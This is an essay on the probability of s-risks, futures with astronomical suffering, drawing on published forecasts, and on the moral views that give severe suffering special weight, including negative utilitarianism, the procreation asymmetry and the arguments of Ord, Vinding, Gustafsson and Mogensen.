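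The precedent is strong evidence about motives. Most people dislike cruelty, yet they have tolerated it on an enormous scale when it was convenient, out of sight, and inflicted on beings that couldn't object. Anthony DiGiovanni's beginner's guide for the Center adds slavery as a second case. Slaveholders mostly wanted labour rather than suffering, and they permitted the suffering because they gave their victims little moral consideration. That history is also mildly encouraging, since governments eventually outlawed slavery. So the belief that a society of mostly decent people would never allow such suffering is clearly a bad reason for calling s-risks negligible.

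The precedent of factory farming is weaker evidence about what will happen next. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that factory farming will more likely than not shrink substantially or end, because people's moral concern is widening and because plant-based or lab-grown meat should become cheaper than raising animals. They admit that meat consumption per person has been rising for more than fifty years. But even if the farms close, the same pattern could recur with other beings that are useful, able to suffer and powerless, and digital minds are the example usually given.

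The analogy with factory farming is incomplete, because a farmer who wants pork has to raise an animal that evolved to feel pain, while someone building a digital worker might be able to leave the pain out. The guide says it is unclear how feasible this would be. If it is very easy, suffering digital workers are unlikely by default, because even slight concern for them would be enough to prevent it. If it is hard or expensive, those in charge may not bother. Factory farming shows how little people will pay to spare others, but we can't use it to estimate how much sparing digital minds would cost.

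It is also little evidence about s-risks from malice or war, which have grimmer precedents. The guide points out that sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism tend to occur in the same people, so those who would enjoy causing suffering may also be unusually good at manipulating others and unusually keen to gain power. Dictators have been cruel on a large scale, and a future one might have better technology and a more stable regime.

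### What nobody has thought of

Baumann's point about scenarios nobody has imagined is hard to test, but it is a reason to doubt extreme confidence about the future. Althaus and Gloor report in the Center's essay that some notable members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had privately estimated that the future would contain a million units of happiness for every unit of suffering. Althaus and Gloor think this figure is far too high because it leaves almost no room for having misunderstood something.

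Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose a woman is 99 per cent sure of a theory on which the ratio of happiness to suffering is a million to one. The remaining one per cent covers the possibility that the theory is wrong in some way she can't foresee. In that case, she assumes, a future of the same size would contain equal amounts of happiness and suffering. She should then expect only about 199 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, because nearly all the expected suffering comes from that one per cent. Even if her doubt were only one in ten thousand, the figure would be about 19,600 to one. To stay near a million to one, she would have to be almost certain that the theory was right.

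However, 199 to one would still be a wonderful future. Things nobody has thought of could include new sources of joy as well as misery. Allowing for them pulls extreme estimates toward the middle, including an estimate that suffering will predominate by a million to one. This argument gives us good reason not to treat s-risks as negligible, but little reason to think that the future will be bad.

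In *Axiological Cluelessness*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Kruus (2025) takes the argument from ignorance much further, suggesting that we may have no idea whether the distant future will be good or bad. He grants for the sake of argument that human welfare and morals have been improving, but asks why anyone should expect these trends to last. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent 20 years studying experts' political and economic forecasts and found that their accuracy declined toward chance about five years out. The International Monetary Fund's main economic outlook goes only two years ahead, and some demographers think population forecasts should stop at about 30 years. Yet well-known arguments for preventing extinction assume that people will have good lives for between a hundred million and ten billion years.

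The comparison isn't entirely fair. Economists fail to predict next decade's growth because it depends on many details, whereas a very general tendency, such as people looking after their own interests, might continue through many upheavals. Still, Kruus is right that nobody has a track record of forecasting over such periods.

If he is right about our complete ignorance, people who work on s-risks would have to treat a bad future as about as likely as a good one, which is gloomier than most of them are. But they would also have trouble telling which of their actions would make s-risks less likely. The guide suggests looking for events in the near future that could lock civilisation into a lasting state more prone to s-risks, since we only have to foresee the event and not everything that follows from it. Identifying those states could still be very difficult, according to the guide.

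### The case for expecting a good future

The philosopher William MacAskill said in a 2022 interview about his book *What We Owe the Future* that the historical evidence and the theoretical arguments on whether the future will be good were both pretty weak. The interview was with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation he co-founded.

The historical evidence is hard to interpret because humans make up so little of the history of life. By MacAskill's very rough count, fish account for about 80 per cent of all the years that vertebrates have lived, and humans for less than a thousandth of one per cent. Whether life so far has been good therefore depends largely on what it is like to be a fish, which he guesses is about neutral most of the time. He finds the trend since the Industrial Revolution more encouraging. Life has got much better for beings who can plan and control their circumstances.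 For beings who can't, the trend is unclear, and animals on factory farms are plainly worse off. MacAskill expects the distant future to consist mainly of beings who can look after themselves.

MacAskill finds the theoretical argument, which is about motives, much more powerful. Many people pursue good things because they are good, but hardly anyone pursues bad things because they are bad. So it is fairly easy to describe how the best possible future might come about. Humanity would get through its present dangers, think carefully about what is worth having, and set out to create it. The worst possible future would require everyone to agree to make the world as terrible as they could. He thinks we may well waste most of the value we could achieve, but that the range of likely outcomes "skews positive".

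Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a more detailed version. They compare the preferences of whoever controls the future with the preferences we would have after ideal reflection. The two might be parallel, with future people wanting what we would want; orthogonal, with future people caring about things that seem neutral to us; or anti-parallel, with future people valuing exactly what we think is bad. Exact opposition is very unlikely because there are so many possible things to want. If future people have powerful technology and their aims are somewhere between parallel and orthogonal to ours, the future should contain more that we would welcome than regret.

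They apply this to powerless beings too. Future civilisations might create large numbers of digital minds to do work, and not care how those minds feel. But if even a few people made minds designed to be happy, that happiness could outweigh the workers' suffering, because the happy minds would probably contain much more welfare, for the same resources, than the working minds contained suffering.

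A more familiar argument is that technology makes suffering easier to avoid, so even people who care about it only slightly will prevent most of it. Baumann thinks this has some merit, but replies that cheap methods can be cruel, as in factory farming, and that the argument doesn't apply when someone causes suffering on purpose or uses it as a weapon.

MacAskill's argument from motives gives good reason to think the worst possible future is unlikely, but an s-risk could be far less bad than that and could happen without anyone wanting it. Between a world devoted to happiness and one devoted to misery, there is a wide range of futures in which those in charge pursue other goals and don't mind how much suffering they cause. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that some of the most discussed s-risks are harmful side effects, and that such side effects have outweighed people's good intentions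 before.

It is much less clear whether indifference tends to produce more suffering than happiness. Althaus and Gloor note that an indifferent process might accidentally create happy minds as well as miserable ones. They still expect the bad accidents to be worse, partly because what people value is complicated and hard to produce by chance, whereas intense pain is bad almost however it arises. For example, many people wouldn't care much about a few seconds of intense happiness in a mind with no past or future. This argument depends partly on values, so someone who thinks a moment of bliss is as good as a moment of agony is bad, regardless of context, has no reason to accept the asymmetry.

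Brauner and Grosse-Holz also tried extrapolating from the present. Their mathematical model estimates the value of spreading a civilisation like ours through space, along with its farm animals and wildlife. If each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, the result is positive because happy humans dominate the total. If each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, the result is negative because suffering wild animals dominate. An animal with a ten-thousandth of our neurons counts for a ten-thousandth of a person under the first rule and a hundredth under the second. Nobody knows which rule is right, if either is, and the model's other low-confidence assumptions could also reverse the result. They conclude that extrapolation leaves it unclear whether such a future would be good. Mainly because of the argument about preferences, they say that space colonisation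 looks positive on most views that count only welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them.

It also isn't very reassuring that later generations could decide not to settle space if they saw that it would go badly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that only fairly wise, unselfish and well-coordinated people would make that choice, and those people would probably have settled space decently anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, who would settle space regardless.

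These arguments make it reasonable to expect more happiness than suffering. They also suggest that s-risks, especially deliberate ones, are somewhat less likely. But they are far from showing that the odds are negligible, and their proponents don't claim to have shown this.

### What people who worry about s-risks expect

Althaus and Gloor expect more happiness than suffering in the future, plausibly by quite a large margin. They are less hopeful about the median future, the one in the middle when all possible futures are ranked from worst to best. Most of the happiness they expect comes from a few unlikely futures that contain vast amounts of it.

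Suppose there are a hundred equally likely futures. Five contain a surplus of 10,000 units of happiness each, and the other 95 contain a surplus of 10 units of suffering each. The average is a surplus of about 490 units of happiness, even though 95 of the 100 futures are bad. Someone with this forecast could honestly call herself an optimist about the average and a pessimist about what will probably happen. Althaus and Gloor's doubts are much milder than this.

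They also seem to think that astronomical suffering is likely. They call it "a likely outcome" in a heading, although below it they write only that the chance of at least one such scenario "may be fairly high".

DiGiovanni is more cautious in his guide. He thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, and he lists some general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable: there is no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future for purposes other than causing suffering. He also thinks that if no s-risk occurs, future people might eliminate severe suffering by default, since they would have the means and the will. He still argues that avoiding the worst cases may be a top priority even for an overall optimist. The guide and the essay don't necessarily contradict each other, because a catastrophe can be astronomical in scale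 without being among the worst.

Brian Tomasik makes the gloomiest of the well-known forecasts. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, revised until 2019), he gives a probability of about 70 per cent that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevented. He counts only suffering, and says in a footnote that colonisation would plausibly increase happiness too and that some people think this makes up for the risk. His estimate is therefore compatible with a future that is very good on balance, and with a falling share of beings who suffer.

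Tomasik's main reason is scale. Life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured much more could run many times as many minds, and total suffering would grow unless hardly any of them suffered. Colonists might also reduce suffering, for instance by rescuing wild animals on other planets, but Tomasik doubts that this would make up for it. We don't know of any such animals, and if we found some, environmentalists might want to leave them alone. Colonists could also spread Earth's wildlife, which we know can suffer, to planets that have none.

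The remaining 30 per cent is for the possibility that technological development prevents more suffering than it causes. This could happen, for example, if aliens would otherwise settle the same region of space and treat other minds worse than we would. In Tomasik's example, colonisation guided by human values causes half as much suffering as colonisation by aliens. If humans have an even chance of losing control of their expansion, and losing control is as bad as leaving it to the aliens, then human colonisation causes 0.75 units of expected suffering for every unit the aliens would cause. Human colonisation is therefore better only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 75 per cent. Tomasik finds a chance that high hard to defend, but says that uncertainty about the assumptions in such calculations is a main reason he isn't sure whether colonisation would be good or bad.

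He also raises the possibility that future people will discover that ordinary physical processes contain suffering, and find ways to change them. He thinks there is perhaps a 10 per cent chance that he would come to see suffering as that widespread if he reflected enough. The forecast depends on so many unsettled questions that his 70 per cent is best read as a rough statement of which way he leans.

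In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent, but expects a future in which we survive to be less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible ones. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in the same series, he had earlier put the second figure below one per cent. A future a tenth as good as the best could still be wonderful compared with today's world, so these estimates are less pessimistic than they look. MacAskill is mostly concerned with how much good we will miss, and he expects people to fail to create good things more often than they create bad ones.

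He does say that s-risks might be the top priority, depending on a person's values and how much she thinks anyone can do about them. In draft work that allows for uncertainty between moral views, he estimates that bad things such as suffering should get about four to ten times the weight of good things such as happiness. He still suspects that making good futures better is generally more important, though he is far from certain. This is partly because, he notes, reducing s-risks has proved so difficult that many people who focus on them have concluded that they are "clueless".

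None of these figures comes from a survey, and they are answers to different questions. Individual comments elsewhere are no firmer. In a *Discussion Thread* for an online debate week about existential choices, one participant said the future's value is positive if civilisation survives, "but not robustly so". The published forecasts don't establish how likely s-risks are, but they show that prominent people who worry about s-risks don't all expect a bleak future.

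### How likely is likely enough?

Baumann's condition is enough for someone to think that s-risks deserve some attention. A person who expects a very good future can still want precautions against s-risks, just as people install smoke alarms without expecting a fire, provided she doesn't think s-risks are practically impossible. The arguments about precedents and unforeseen scenarios support at least the claim that they are not.

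Making s-risks the top priority requires more, because other dangers also need attention. Suppose the future has three possible outcomes: extinction, which we count as zero, a good future with V units of happiness, or a disaster with V units of suffering. Let *e* be the chance of extinction, *q* the chance of disaster and *w* the moral weight a person gives to suffering. Assume that preventing either extinction or disaster leads to a good future.

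If we reduce the chance of extinction by some share, say a tenth, we gain a tenth of *e* × V. If we reduce the chance of disaster by a tenth, we gain a tenth of *q* × (V + *w*V), because we avoid the suffering and get the happiness as well. The two are equally valuable when

*q* = *e* / (1 + *w*).

If the chance of extinction is 20 per cent, this gives the following break-even chances.

| Moral weight on suffering | Chance of disaster at which the two priorities tie |
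|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

Someone who gives suffering no extra weight therefore needs to think there is about a one-in-ten chance of disaster. This is a far stronger claim than saying that the probability isn't negligible. But she doesn't have to think that disaster is more likely than not, or that the future will be bad on balance. With a 20 per cent chance of extinction, a 10 per cent chance of disaster and a 70 per cent chance of a good future, the expected surplus of happiness is still 60 per cent of V.

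If she agreed with DiGiovanni that the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction, she would need another reason to put them first. With a one per cent chance of disaster, for instance, the disaster would have to contain 19 times as much suffering as the good future contains happiness. Alternatively, s-risks might be easier to reduce, so that the same effort removed a larger share of the danger. DiGiovanni thinks they might be, partly because so few people work on them, but he says this is unclear. He acknowledges that their low probability limits the value of reducing them for anyone who thinks the expected value of the future is highly positive.

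A person who gives suffering a hundred times as much weight would need a chance of only one in five hundred. Baumann's modest claim is nearly enough to make s-risks her top priority as well as a legitimate concern. But the formula compares s-risks only with extinction. If MacAskill is right that most futures in which we survive fall far short of the best, improving those futures may be better than reducing s-risks or preventing extinction for people who give suffering little extra weight.

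People who prioritize preventing extinction also need a forecast. As the Sentience Institute points out in an essay, that priority depends on assuming that human survival and expansion into space have a highly positive expected value. Someone who assumes this is claiming to know much more about how the future will go than someone who puts the chance of a disaster at one in 500.

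## Which moral views give severe suffering special weight?

The one-in-500 figure is based on the assumption that suffering counts a hundred times as much as happiness. Giving suffering that much weight requires a reason, and the reasons philosophers have offered lead to quite different views. How much happiness to expect matters on views that give happiness less weight than suffering, but not on views that give it none.

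### Four kinds of negative utilitarianism

In 1945 Karl Popper wrote that human suffering makes "a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help", and that there is no similar call to make someone happier who is already doing well. In a 1958 reply, R. N. Smart called the doctrine that we should minimise suffering "negative utilitarianism", and objected that its followers would have to support destroying the world. The name is still used, although Popper wasn't a utilitarian.

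In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Ord distinguishes four versions of negative utilitarianism. On the absolute version, only suffering counts. On the lexical version, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however slight, so it can only break ties. On the lexical threshold version, happiness can outweigh some suffering, but no amount of it can outweigh suffering beyond a certain point. On the weak version, enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, but suffering counts for more.

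If a negative utilitarian learned that the future will contain a thousand times more happiness than she thought, and just as much suffering, her reaction would depend on which version she holds. An absolute negative utilitarian would have no reason to change her view of the future. The extra happiness would matter to a lexical negative utilitarian only when she chose between options with exactly the same expected suffering, which hardly ever happens. It would make no difference to a threshold negative utilitarian if any of the suffering lies beyond her threshold, but otherwise it could change her view completely. For a weak negative utilitarian, the expected ratio of suffering to happiness would fall to a thousandth of what it was, so she should think the future is well worth having unless she gives suffering enormous weight.

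Even absolute negative utilitarians need some forecasts to decide how to reduce suffering, though not to decide whether reducing it comes first. One who thought that nobody could influence the distant future would do better to work on factory farming than on s-risks. They would also have to ask whether a surviving civilisation would cause more suffering than it prevented, which is the question behind Tomasik's calculation about aliens.

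Ord also describes two positions that a classical utilitarian can hold purely because of factual beliefs. The first, which he calls strong practically-negative utilitarianism, is that suffering outweighs happiness in all or most human lives. The second is only that relieving suffering is often more effective than promoting happiness. Ord finds this weaker position perfectly reasonable and expects almost all classical utilitarians to agree with it.

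In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, Magnus Vinding points out that human lives are a tiny part of what a utilitarian has to consider. Someone might think that most people are happy and still conclude, because there are so many animals, that relieving suffering is nearly always the best use of money.

### Views that are not utilitarian

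Someone can give priority to suffering without accepting the utilitarian idea that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld defended a duty to relieve suffering in his book *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999). He gives suffering more moral weight than happiness, but he treats the duty to relieve suffering as one moral requirement among others. Vinding cites him as someone whose other values would rule out destroying the world to end suffering.

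Mayerfeld also defines suffering more broadly than as a sensation of pain. *Why we should be experientialists about suffering* quotes his definition of it as "a state of feeling bad overall" at a particular moment. A woman who pricks her finger while laughing with friends probably still feels good overall, so she isn't suffering in his sense. This makes his view much less vulnerable to pinprick examples than lexical negative utilitarianism is.

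Other writers prohibit certain tradeoffs. Knutsson and Vinding describe Ohlsson's (1979) view that we may never benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if doing so means somebody else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. He called this the Principle of Unacceptable Tradeoffs and gave it precedence over everything else. Because no amount of benefit can justify these harms under the principle, it doesn't fit a system of moral weights.

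A person can also end up focusing on suffering without believing anything unusual about it. Suppose she thinks that adding happy people to the world doesn't make it better. Knutsson and Vinding point out that this alone doesn't make suffering a priority, since she could think that preserving certain paintings matters most. But if her other values are ordinary, then on her view a vast future lacks most of the value people hope for, while the misery in it still counts.

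Knutsson and Vinding go further and find it plausible that nothing is good for its own sake. They compare the world to empty space, which they regard as flawless rather than as a waste of potential. On this view, a life can be more or less flawed, but it can't be better than flawless. They acknowledge that this idea is controversial and say that the priority they give to suffering doesn't depend on it.

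### Urgency

Knutsson and Vinding argue from urgency. They compare relieving someone's severe suffering from starvation or violent oppression, without making her any happier than that, with giving more intense pleasure to a person whose life is free of problems, or creating new people with good lives. Helping the victim seems urgent, while the alternatives can wait indefinitely without anything going wrong. Ordinary language fits this judgement, because we use words like "emergency" for the threat of serious harm and never for a shortage of bliss, and we call people monsters for cruelty but hardly for failing to create happiness. They conclude that preventing severe suffering is always more important than creating positive value, if positive value exists at all.

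Ord thinks that examples like this confuse suffering with being badly off. To test this, he proposes a choice between sparing a very happy and fortunate person some minor suffering and giving some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. If you would rather help the wretched person, or even hesitate, then concern for the worst off at least partly moved you in the original comparison. Many philosophers accept that concern without being negative utilitarians.

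The test works well for minor suffering, but the argument from urgency is about severe suffering. Suppose a man who has had a wonderful life is trapped in a burning car, and we can spend the next ten minutes either rescuing him or cheering up someone who has always been lonely. Nearly everyone would rescue the man, even if he were certain to survive and recover without help. Concern for people whose lives have gone badly can't explain that choice. Concern for whoever is worst off at the moment could, but in practice that comes close to giving priority to severe suffering.

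The argument has a bigger gap, because something can make a future much better without being urgent. Urgency concerns what we have to do now, while comparing whole futures means judging which is better. Ord observes that many people think happiness is good, and even that it can outweigh suffering, but deny that we have any duty to create it. On their view, creating happiness is like giving a large sum to charity, which is admirable but optional.

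More recently, Kious (2025), in *How Much Does Suffering Matter?*, denied that suffering has special moral significance. He writes mainly about medicine, where people often say that relieving suffering is the primary goal. He understands suffering as distress in response to a threat to something one cares about. This definition matters a good deal for s-risks because a simple mind in raw pain might not care about anything, and so might not be suffering, though it plainly would be on Mayerfeld's definition. A defender of the argument from urgency could accept what Kious says about distress and restrict her claim to agony.

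### Compensation

Popper also wrote that pain can't be outweighed by pleasure, "and especially not one man's pain by another man's pleasure". The idea is that someone who endures a painful operation to gain many healthy years benefits from it herself, but a person in agony gets nothing from the bliss of a billion strangers. She hasn't agreed to the arrangement, and may be unable to. So it isn't clear what calling her suffering "outweighed" means, beyond the claim that adding up everyone's happiness and suffering gives a positive total. Vinding (2020), in *On purported positive goods "outweighing" suffering*, puts the burden of proof on people who use the word, and thinks they have rarely justified it.

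Mayerfeld supports a similar conclusion with William James's thought experiment, in which a whole society's happiness depends on the torment of one lost soul. Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, where one child is kept in misery, is a later version. Many readers side with the citizens who walk away from the city. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, thinks this reaction is weak evidence about whether happiness can outweigh suffering. The citizens use the child as a means to their own happiness, which seems wrong whatever the totals of happiness and suffering are. Leaving doesn't help the child either, so those who go are better understood as refusing to be accomplices than as making the world better.

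Mogensen therefore changes the story. The child now lives in a distant country, and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her, but people would have to destroy the city to rescue her. Mogensen no longer feels that they must rescue her. Mayerfeld has considered a similar change and says his intuition stays the same. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Vinding objects that the new story involves destroying a city, which could be wrong for other reasons. He also points out that the child's misery is mild compared with the worst that can happen to a person. Both criticisms seem fair. A cleaner test would be to ask whether to create both the city and the child or neither, with the child suffering something much worse.

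One problem with the compensation argument is that it also applies to relief from pain. If other people's happiness can't compensate the victim because she gets none of it, their relief can't compensate her either. Yet nearly everyone who works on s-risks would let one person suffer to spare a million others the same fate. They could reply that each of the million has a claim to help as strong as the victim's, whereas a person who doesn't exist, or is already content, has no claim to be made blissful. This reply may well be right, but it makes the argument depend on urgency, or on the idea that merely possible happy people have no claims on us, as well as on the fact that the benefits go to somebody else.

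### Creating miserable people and happy people

Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, imagines a button that would create a man called Zeke, whose life would contain sixty years of suffering and no happiness. Pressing it would require no sacrifice from anyone, but it would clearly be wrong. If the button would create a happy person instead, most people don't think anyone has a duty to press it. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, says that most people, or at least most secular people in the West, accept a strong form of it, on which there is no moral reason at all to create someone just because they would be happy.

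One explanation is that moral reasons come from what is good or bad for particular people. If you create Zeke, whose life would be miserable, he will have a complaint, but nobody misses out if you don't create the happy man, because he never exists. Nearly everyone in the distant future is a merely possible person, so by this reasoning we have no reason to bring about the trillions of happy lives in the best scenarios and strong reason to prevent the miserable ones in the worst. Someone could reach this conclusion while counting happiness and suffering equally within every life. They need only object to lives that are bad for those who live them, not to ordinary pain in lives that are good overall.

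The asymmetry has proved hard to justify. McMahan once wrote that the prospects for a compelling theoretical defence were not promising. *A portable defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* (2017) argues that we can avoid one charge of inconsistency by treating creation as a process that takes time. In *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons*, forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, Li finds a similar pattern in reasons of self-interest and reasons for belief. For example, you have no reason of self-interest to acquire a new desire just because you could satisfy it, but you do have reason to avoid one that would only be frustrated. If Li is right, the procreation asymmetry is less unusual than it looks.

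Chappell (2016), in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, argues that common sense never supported the strong version of the asymmetry. He says people reject a duty to have children and then wrongly conclude that there is nothing good about creating happy people. Similarly, we needn't give away everything we own, but it doesn't follow that the welfare of the poor doesn't matter. A duty to have children would be extremely demanding, since pregnancy alone is arguably more of a burden than donating a kidney, while the duty not to have a miserable child is hardly a burden, because no decent person would want to have one.

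Chappell then removes the burden. In his example, a colony of flourishing people will pop into existence in some distant, inaccessible place unless you pick and eat a particular apple. He thinks you clearly have a good reason to leave the apple alone, and that eating it would probably be wrong. Yet he accepts a weaker asymmetry, on which we have more reason to prevent bad lives than to create good ones. To justify it, he suggests that we may give extra weight to people who will exist whatever we do, and so discount the interest that possible people have in being created. But we can't discount their interest in not being miserable, because if we did so and let them come into existence, they would be real people with full claims on us, and we would predictably regret it.

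Chappell's case rests on the claim that it is good in itself for people with flourishing lives to exist. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"*, Vinding suspects that we accept this claim because we picture such people doing good for others, and that it may lose much of its appeal once we imagine each of them living in complete isolation. If the lives in the colony contain suffering, loss and death, he argues, eating the apple would spare the colonists all of that, and nobody would be worse off for not existing. If their lives contain none of these, he thinks the example has limited relevance to real decisions about having children.

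The apple example already partly answers the fair point about good effects, because the colony is cut off from everyone else and many people will still want to leave the apple alone. Vinding's reply about opportunity costs is better. Even if creating flourishing people is good, Chappell hasn't shown, and doesn't claim to have shown, that it could ever justify failing to prevent extreme suffering with the same resources. The apple example makes it hard to believe that happy lives have no value, but the choice is between a colony and a piece of fruit, so it doesn't show what the colony is worth compared with a life like Zeke's.

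### Ord's case against negative utilitarianism

Ord objects to each of the four versions of negative utilitarianism he distinguishes. Against the absolute version, he imagines a utopia of love and excitement, without suffering, that is about to lose almost all its joy. The inhabitants will be left with muzak and potatoes, and will not mind. An absolute negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent this. A lexical negative utilitarian does, but would also have to reduce the entire utopia to muzak and potatoes if doing so would spare a single inhabitant from pricking her thumb on a rose thorn.

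Vinding thinks these examples work partly because they begin in utopia. Words like "threat" and "lose" make us imagine a disappointment that nobody in the story feels. He suggests starting from an empty world and choosing whether to fill it with blissful people or with perfectly untroubled ones. Epicureans and many Buddhists would say that the untroubled people lack nothing. This is a good correction, and it makes the charge of craziness look unfair. But many people would still choose the blissful world, and most of them would do so even if its only drawback were one pinprick. The pinprick is a serious problem for the lexical version, but much less of one for people whose concern is severe suffering.

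Ord argues that the threshold version has to set its threshold at an arbitrary point, because agony shades into mild pain by barely noticeable steps. He also distrusts our intuitions about large numbers, since a million victims and a billion happy people feel like similar numbers to us. Vinding (2022) replies that we are probably biased in the opposite direction too, because we can't imagine how intense the worst suffering is.

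Ord's main objection to weak views concerns trade-offs. People go to the gym and run for the bus because they think the result is worth the discomfort. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, where each unit changes a person's well-being by the same amount. Someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness has to score the exchange as 10 − 50 = −40 and call it a moral loss. Ord thinks it is absurd to oppose an exchange that makes everyone better off.

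Vinding replies that the extra weight can go into the account of well-being instead. If we measure happiness and suffering by how intense they feel, a weak negative utilitarian can say that suffering harms a person more than equally intense happiness benefits him, so the exchange was never good for anyone. Philosophers including Mayerfeld have defended asymmetries of this kind. This reply answers the objection to weak views, but the weak negative utilitarian now has to tell people who are glad they made such an exchange that they are wrong about their own good. Her view also becomes hard to tell apart from classical utilitarianism with a different conversion from intensity to well-being, as with Ada's change of units.

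Ord also says that people who think the average human life is bad overall must, other things being equal, welcome the murder of an average person or the death of their own mother. Vinding answers that classical utilitarians face the same implication about anyone whose remaining years will contain more suffering than happiness. They avoid it in practice by pointing to grief, fear and the good that people do for others, and negative utilitarians can do the same. Some negative utilitarians count frustrated wishes as well as pain, so they can say that murder is bad for the victim. A weak negative utilitarian faces the objection only if she thinks the average human life is bad overall, and that judgment depends on facts about how lives go as well as on values.

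Knutsson disputes Ord's claim that no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism, listing academics who endorsed it or something close to it. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, for instance, describe themselves as members of the negative utilitarian family. Vinding adds that Ord's real target is the idea that suffering and happiness aren't symmetrical, which has had many more defenders.

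### Gustafsson's counterexamples

Many objections to negative utilitarianism, such as the one about murder, apply equally to classical utilitarianism. Gustafsson (2022) accepts this in *Against negative utilitarianism* and offers a case meant to count against only the negative view, which Vinding quotes in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*. In one outcome, everybody has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person is tortured for a century while everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If a century of torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, then with more than a trillion people, the blissful outcome contains more total pain. A negative utilitarian who adds up pain therefore has to choose the torture. Gustafsson says that almost everything counts against that choice, since the blissful outcome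 is more equal, contains less torture and is overwhelmingly in everyone's interest.

Vinding constructs a parallel case against classical utilitarianism. In one outcome, everyone feels neutral for a century and then has one tiny pain. In the other, one person is tortured for a century, and everyone else has fifty years of tiny pains, fifty years of equally intense tiny pleasures, and then two more tiny pleasures. For a classical utilitarian, the fifty-year stretches cancel out, so each of these people is three tiny units better off than in the first outcome. With enough people, those gains outweigh the torture. In a harsher version, the first outcome is a painless century for all, and in the second, everyone else has fifty years of torture, fifty years of matching pleasure, and one tiny pleasure.

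Gustafsson replies in a footnote that if the tiny pleasures really match the tiny pains, most people should prefer to have them, and that anyone who disagrees is picturing pleasures that are too weak. Vinding says this assumes the point in dispute, and he is right that the reply doesn't make the torture more acceptable. But Vinding's first case isn't a perfect parallel to Gustafsson's. By the classical utilitarian's own standard, nearly everybody in Vinding's case gains a little and one person loses enormously, which is a familiar problem for any theory that adds up small amounts. The negative utilitarian in Gustafsson's case chooses what almost everyone would agree is worse for every single person.

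Neither of these cases troubles someone who thinks that torture is worse than any number of pinpricks, because she would choose bliss for all. Gustafsson challenges her view with another choice. Either everyone has a century of bliss, followed for one person by the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe, or everyone has a century of pain just below that level. Her principle requires the century of pain. Vinding suggests that she could draw the line between discomfort and genuine pain, so that the second outcome would contain nothing worse than discomfort. That may help someone with a very low threshold, but not people who give absolute priority only to extreme agony, because pain just below their threshold would be nearly unbearable. They need his other reply, that extreme suffering can be worse than any amount of mild suffering without a sharp line anywhere between them.

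### Mogensen's derivation

Mogensen starts from principles that many people find plausible before they see what they imply. He uses them to answer whether any happiness could outweigh torture. Following Ord, he calls the result lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, although it is only a claim about which populations are better and has no implications for what anyone ought to do. It concerns whole lives rather than moments of pain.

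Mogensen's argument relies on two main premises. The first is that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, would be worse than any number of "lousy" lives, meaning lives that only just fail to be worth living. The second is that however many wonderful lives we add to the world, adding enough lousy lives alongside them makes the outcome worse than if we had added nobody. Mogensen also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people who are the same in both outcomes don't affect the ranking.

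He first argues that if ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of lousy lives, then so is a single tortured life. Suppose instead that one tortured life were at least as good as some number of lousy lives, say a million. Then ten billion tortured lives would be at least as good as ten billion times a million lousy ones, since we could exchange them one at a time. That contradicts the premise that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of lousy ones.

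Now take any existing population X and any group Y of wonderful lives. By the premise that bad lives can always tip the balance, there is some number *n* of lousy lives that makes the addition of Y a change for the worse. Replacing those *n* lousy lives with one tortured life makes things worse again. With ">" for "is better than", this gives

X > X + Y + *n* lousy lives > X + Y + one tortured life.

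So it is better to add nobody than to add any number of wonderful lives together with one tortured life.

Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion. He thinks its worst implication is that the extinction of all sentient life appears desirable, a point he credits to the philosopher Roger Crisp, and he looks for a way to avoid the conclusion. Giving up the assumption that we can always rank two populations helps little. The argument still shows that some larger number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, outweighs any amount of good. But by one estimate Mogensen cites, the expected number of future people is 10<sup>28</sup>. To keep the expected number of tortured lives below ten billion, each person's risk of having one would have to be less than one in a billion billion.

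A classical utilitarian can reject Mogensen's argument by denying its premise about tortured lives. She thinks that enough lousy lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony, because small losses add up without limit. Many people find this repugnant. Anyone who does accepts that some suffering is worse than any amount of lesser suffering, and Mogensen then argues that no amount of happiness can outweigh such suffering either.

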